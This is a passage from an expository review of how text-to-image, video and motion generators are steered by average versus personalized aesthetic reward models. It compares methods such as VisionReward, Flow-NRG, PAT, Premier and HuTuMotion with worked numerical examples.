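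The predictor was trained on ratings from three sources. The largest was a photography contest site, with about 210 votes per picture. In the second, a collection of generated images, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Only 18 people rated the third. The researchers who assembled the contest data noticed in 2012 that the photographs people disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. Training used only each picture's average rating, so a photograph rated 2 by half the voters and 8 by the rest counted the same as one that everybody rated 5.

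Taylor and colleagues recommend measures that describe a picture, such as how photorealistic it is, rather than a better universal score. The user or developer would then decide whether that quality is desirable.

### The case for a pleasing default

Most prompts do not ask for ugliness, and developers must choose a default style for users who specify none. Tastes also overlap. In a study by Maerten and colleagues, a language model repeatedly rewrote prompts to raise the score that their model predicted for a particular person. People then compared the pictures without knowing how each was made. On an Elo scale, pictures made for the viewer scored 1,065, pictures made for somebody else 1,038 and the originals 1,016. A viewer would therefore choose a picture tailored to another person over the original about 53% of the time.

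Current reward models may not supply this default well. In the same study, pictures optimised for HPSv3 scored 959, so people would choose the original over them about 58% of the time.

Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences until the user asks for something else. A developer could then train prompt-following separately, but their results on whether this helps are mixed. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on GenEval's tasks left its drop almost unchanged, while PrefFlux, which was trained to follow complex prompts, had a slightly smaller drop than FLUX.1 Dev. GenEval's tasks mostly concern objects, numbers and positions, and a generator can get all of these right and still produce a glossy picture. The training would probably have to include prompts that ask for bad lighting or a bleak mood.

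### Separate scores and adjustable weights

VisionReward scores a picture on many qualities and combines the scores in a weighted sum. In principle, a developer could change the weights for each user or prompt. For a user who wants a dark picture, the developer could set the brightness weight to zero or a negative number. The standard weights also reflect an average of people's preferences, and Guo and colleagues argue that they put too much emphasis on brightness, positive emotion and prominent subjects.

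For video, Liu and colleagues, who built VideoReward, offer a method called Flow-NRG that lets the user choose the weights when generating. Flow-NRG applies the weighted total of VideoReward's three scores directly to the noisy video during generation and steers it towards a higher score, so the generator needs no new training. The total has the form

$$R = w_1 s_{\text{visual}} + w_2 s_{\text{motion}} + w_3 s_{\text{match}}$$

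Suppose a prompt asks for a dancer standing still. A video of a still dancer scores 0.2 for motion and 0.9 for matching the prompt, while a video of a moving dancer scores 0.8 and 0.5. With equal weights, the moving dancer wins by 1.3 to 1.1. If the user doubles the weight for matching the prompt, the still dancer wins by 2.0 to 1.8.

Changing the weights on VideoReward's three scores shifts the balance between the qualities they measure, but it cannot capture a taste for something that none of them measures, such as grainy film or angular choreography.

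### Learning one person's taste

A more flexible reply is to fit the reward model to each person's choices. The method in *Personalize at Test Time*, called PAT, starts from a list of about 500 visual attributes, such as art styles, colours and moods. A network compresses them into 50 dimensions, and an evaluator scores every picture on each one. The person's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, which PAT puts into the Bradley-Terry formula:

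$$P_u(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\lambda_u \cdot (s_A - s_B)\right), \qquad \lambda_u = G + b_u$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the lists of scores, and $\lambda_u$ is the person's list of weights, which consists of weights shared by everyone, $G$, and a personal correction, $b_u$. A penalty keeps the correction small unless the person's choices support it, so someone who has made few choices gets predictions close to the average.

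Suppose picture A scores 2 for saturation and 0 for softness, while picture B scores 0 and 1.5. A person who gives saturation a weight of 1 and softness a weight of 0.2 prefers A with a probability of 85%. For a person with weights of −0.5 and 1, the probability is 8%. A single average score could not fit both people.

Among users with 31 to 60 recorded choices, PAT predicted new ones with 77.1% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a model that used the same weights for everyone. The gain was between 5.5 and 7.9 percentage points in all four groups tested, including people with only 11 to 20 choices. These figures may be somewhat too high because the Pick-a-Pic website kept the chosen picture on screen for the next comparison. The same picture could easily appear in both the training and the test pairs, which would help a personal model more than a shared one.

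Maerten and colleagues' method needs only 15 rated pictures from a new person. It uses the ratings to find the five most similar people in its training data and combines what it has learned about them. It reached 66.3% accuracy, against 64.3% for HPSv3. Part of this small gain may not come from personalization, since their model had trained on similar pictures and HPSv3 had not.

They also tested the model on pairs that divided people, where any model that gives each picture the same score for everyone must average 50%. It was right 55.2% of the time for new people and 61.4% for people in its training data, who had typically rated hundreds of pictures. Personal models exist to handle such pairs, but 15 ratings help only a little.

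Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, present PIGReward, a model that writes explanations of a person's earlier choices and uses them to derive criteria for judging new pictures. They tested it partly on 75 sets of answers, each from someone who had ranked five to 15 groups of four pictures. VisionReward agreed with these people only 43% of the time, or 35% with ties left out. But the same study reports 51% for PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, where PickScore's developers measured 70.5%. The study's test therefore evidently differs from the usual one and probably makes average models look worse than they are.

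### From predictions to pictures

Several methods also generate pictures for a particular person. The results in the table are not comparable, because the methods start from different generators and use different judges.

| Source | What a new person supplies | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (2025) | 4 choices | Stable Cascade | 76% |
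| Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Premier* | 8 liked pictures | FLUX.1 Dev | 87.6% |
| *Personalize at Test Time* | 11 choices or more | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 63.0% |
| *PIPE* | Choices between pairs | SDXL | 66.2% |

A program decided the winners for at least two of these rows. For PAT, GPT-5.5 read ten of a person's choices, wrote a profile and judged which picture suited it. For Premier, a network scored the pictures after seeing 20 examples of what the person liked and disliked. Forty experts also preferred Premier's pictures to those of competing methods, but they were guessing another person's taste from six pictures. In the study by Maerten and colleagues, six people judged pictures made for themselves. They would choose these over the originals about 57% of the time, and over pictures made for others about 54% of the time. All six were in the training data, so newcomers might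 benefit less.

Premier describes a new person as a mixture of the 1,000 people it was trained on, and learns only the proportions. This worked better than learning a taste from scratch when the person supplied fewer than eight pictures, and worse when they supplied more. Training a separate small add-on (a LoRA) for each person matched their taste slightly better (0.71 against 0.69), but the add-on followed prompts less well. In one example it drew two aeroplanes instead of three. It also took 1.2 hours per person, compared with 30 minutes for Premier.

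Mixtures are poorly suited to unconventional taste because they can reach only combinations of tastes the training group already had. When Wang and colleagues reduced that group from 1,000 people to 100, the taste score fell from 0.70 to 0.50. For four sets of pictures unlike their training data, including art from particular video games, they learned the taste from scratch instead. *PIPE* also builds its model of each person from a set of basic user types, so it probably has the same limit. The people whose tastes average models fit worst may therefore have to supply the most examples.

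Personal models also do not solve the problem Guo and colleagues began with. Someone who normally likes bright pictures may want a bleak one for a poster about war. A generator steered by that person's usual taste could brighten it, just as one steered by average taste would.

### Personal taste in movement

Users can also ask for anti-aesthetic movement, such as a drunken stagger or a deliberately jerky dance. These movements contain much of what MotionPercept's rankers learned to reject, including bodies tilted past their balance. MotionCritic does not take the prompt as input, so its score cannot reflect whether the user wanted the stagger. Researchers could easily repeat Guo's experiment with such prompts, but none seem to have published a version for movement.

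The closest equivalent to a personal model is a method by Han, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *HuTuMotion*. It leaves the text-to-motion model MLD unchanged and searches for better starting noise, which in MLD is a list of only 256 numbers. The program makes several movements from slightly different noise, and a person ranks them. It then estimates which way to move the noise:

$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\frac{\xi_j - \xi_i}{\mu}$$

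$E$ is the set of pairs in which the person ranked movement $i$ above movement $j$, $\xi$ is the random change that produced each movement, and $\mu$ sets the size of the changes. The program moves the noise opposite to $\tilde{g}$. Suppose one number changed by 0.6 in the best movement, 0.1 in the second and −0.4 in the worst, with $\mu = 1$. Subtracting the better movement's change from the worse one's in each pair gives −0.5, −1.0 and −0.5, which average −0.67, so the program increases that number. The person then ranks a new set, much as Sims's viewers bred pictures.

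Han and colleagues did this for five typical prompts written by ChatGPT. For any other prompt, the program starts near the noise found for the most similar of the five. On HumanML3D, FID fell from 0.473 to 0.295, and the share of movements whose correct description ranked first rose from 48.1% to 49.7%. Movements made from the same prompt became 58% less varied, because they all started from nearly the same noise.

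To personalize the result, a user supplies prompts and continues the ranking from the nearest of the five starting points. The published examples show more exaggerated movements for a user who wanted them. Han and colleagues give no measurements for personalization, so it is unclear how many rankings a user needs or whether the style carries over to new prompts. The method also depends on MLD's short list of noise numbers. A model such as MDM, which generates the movement data directly, is hard to search this way because it has more noise numbers.

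A PAT-like model for movement would need many choices from each of many people, with a record of who made each choice. MotionPercept has such records for its 10 rankers, enough for a first trial, but the rankers all followed the same guidelines about what counts as a fault. Dancers ranking correct performances of the same phrase would give the model more differences in taste to learn from.
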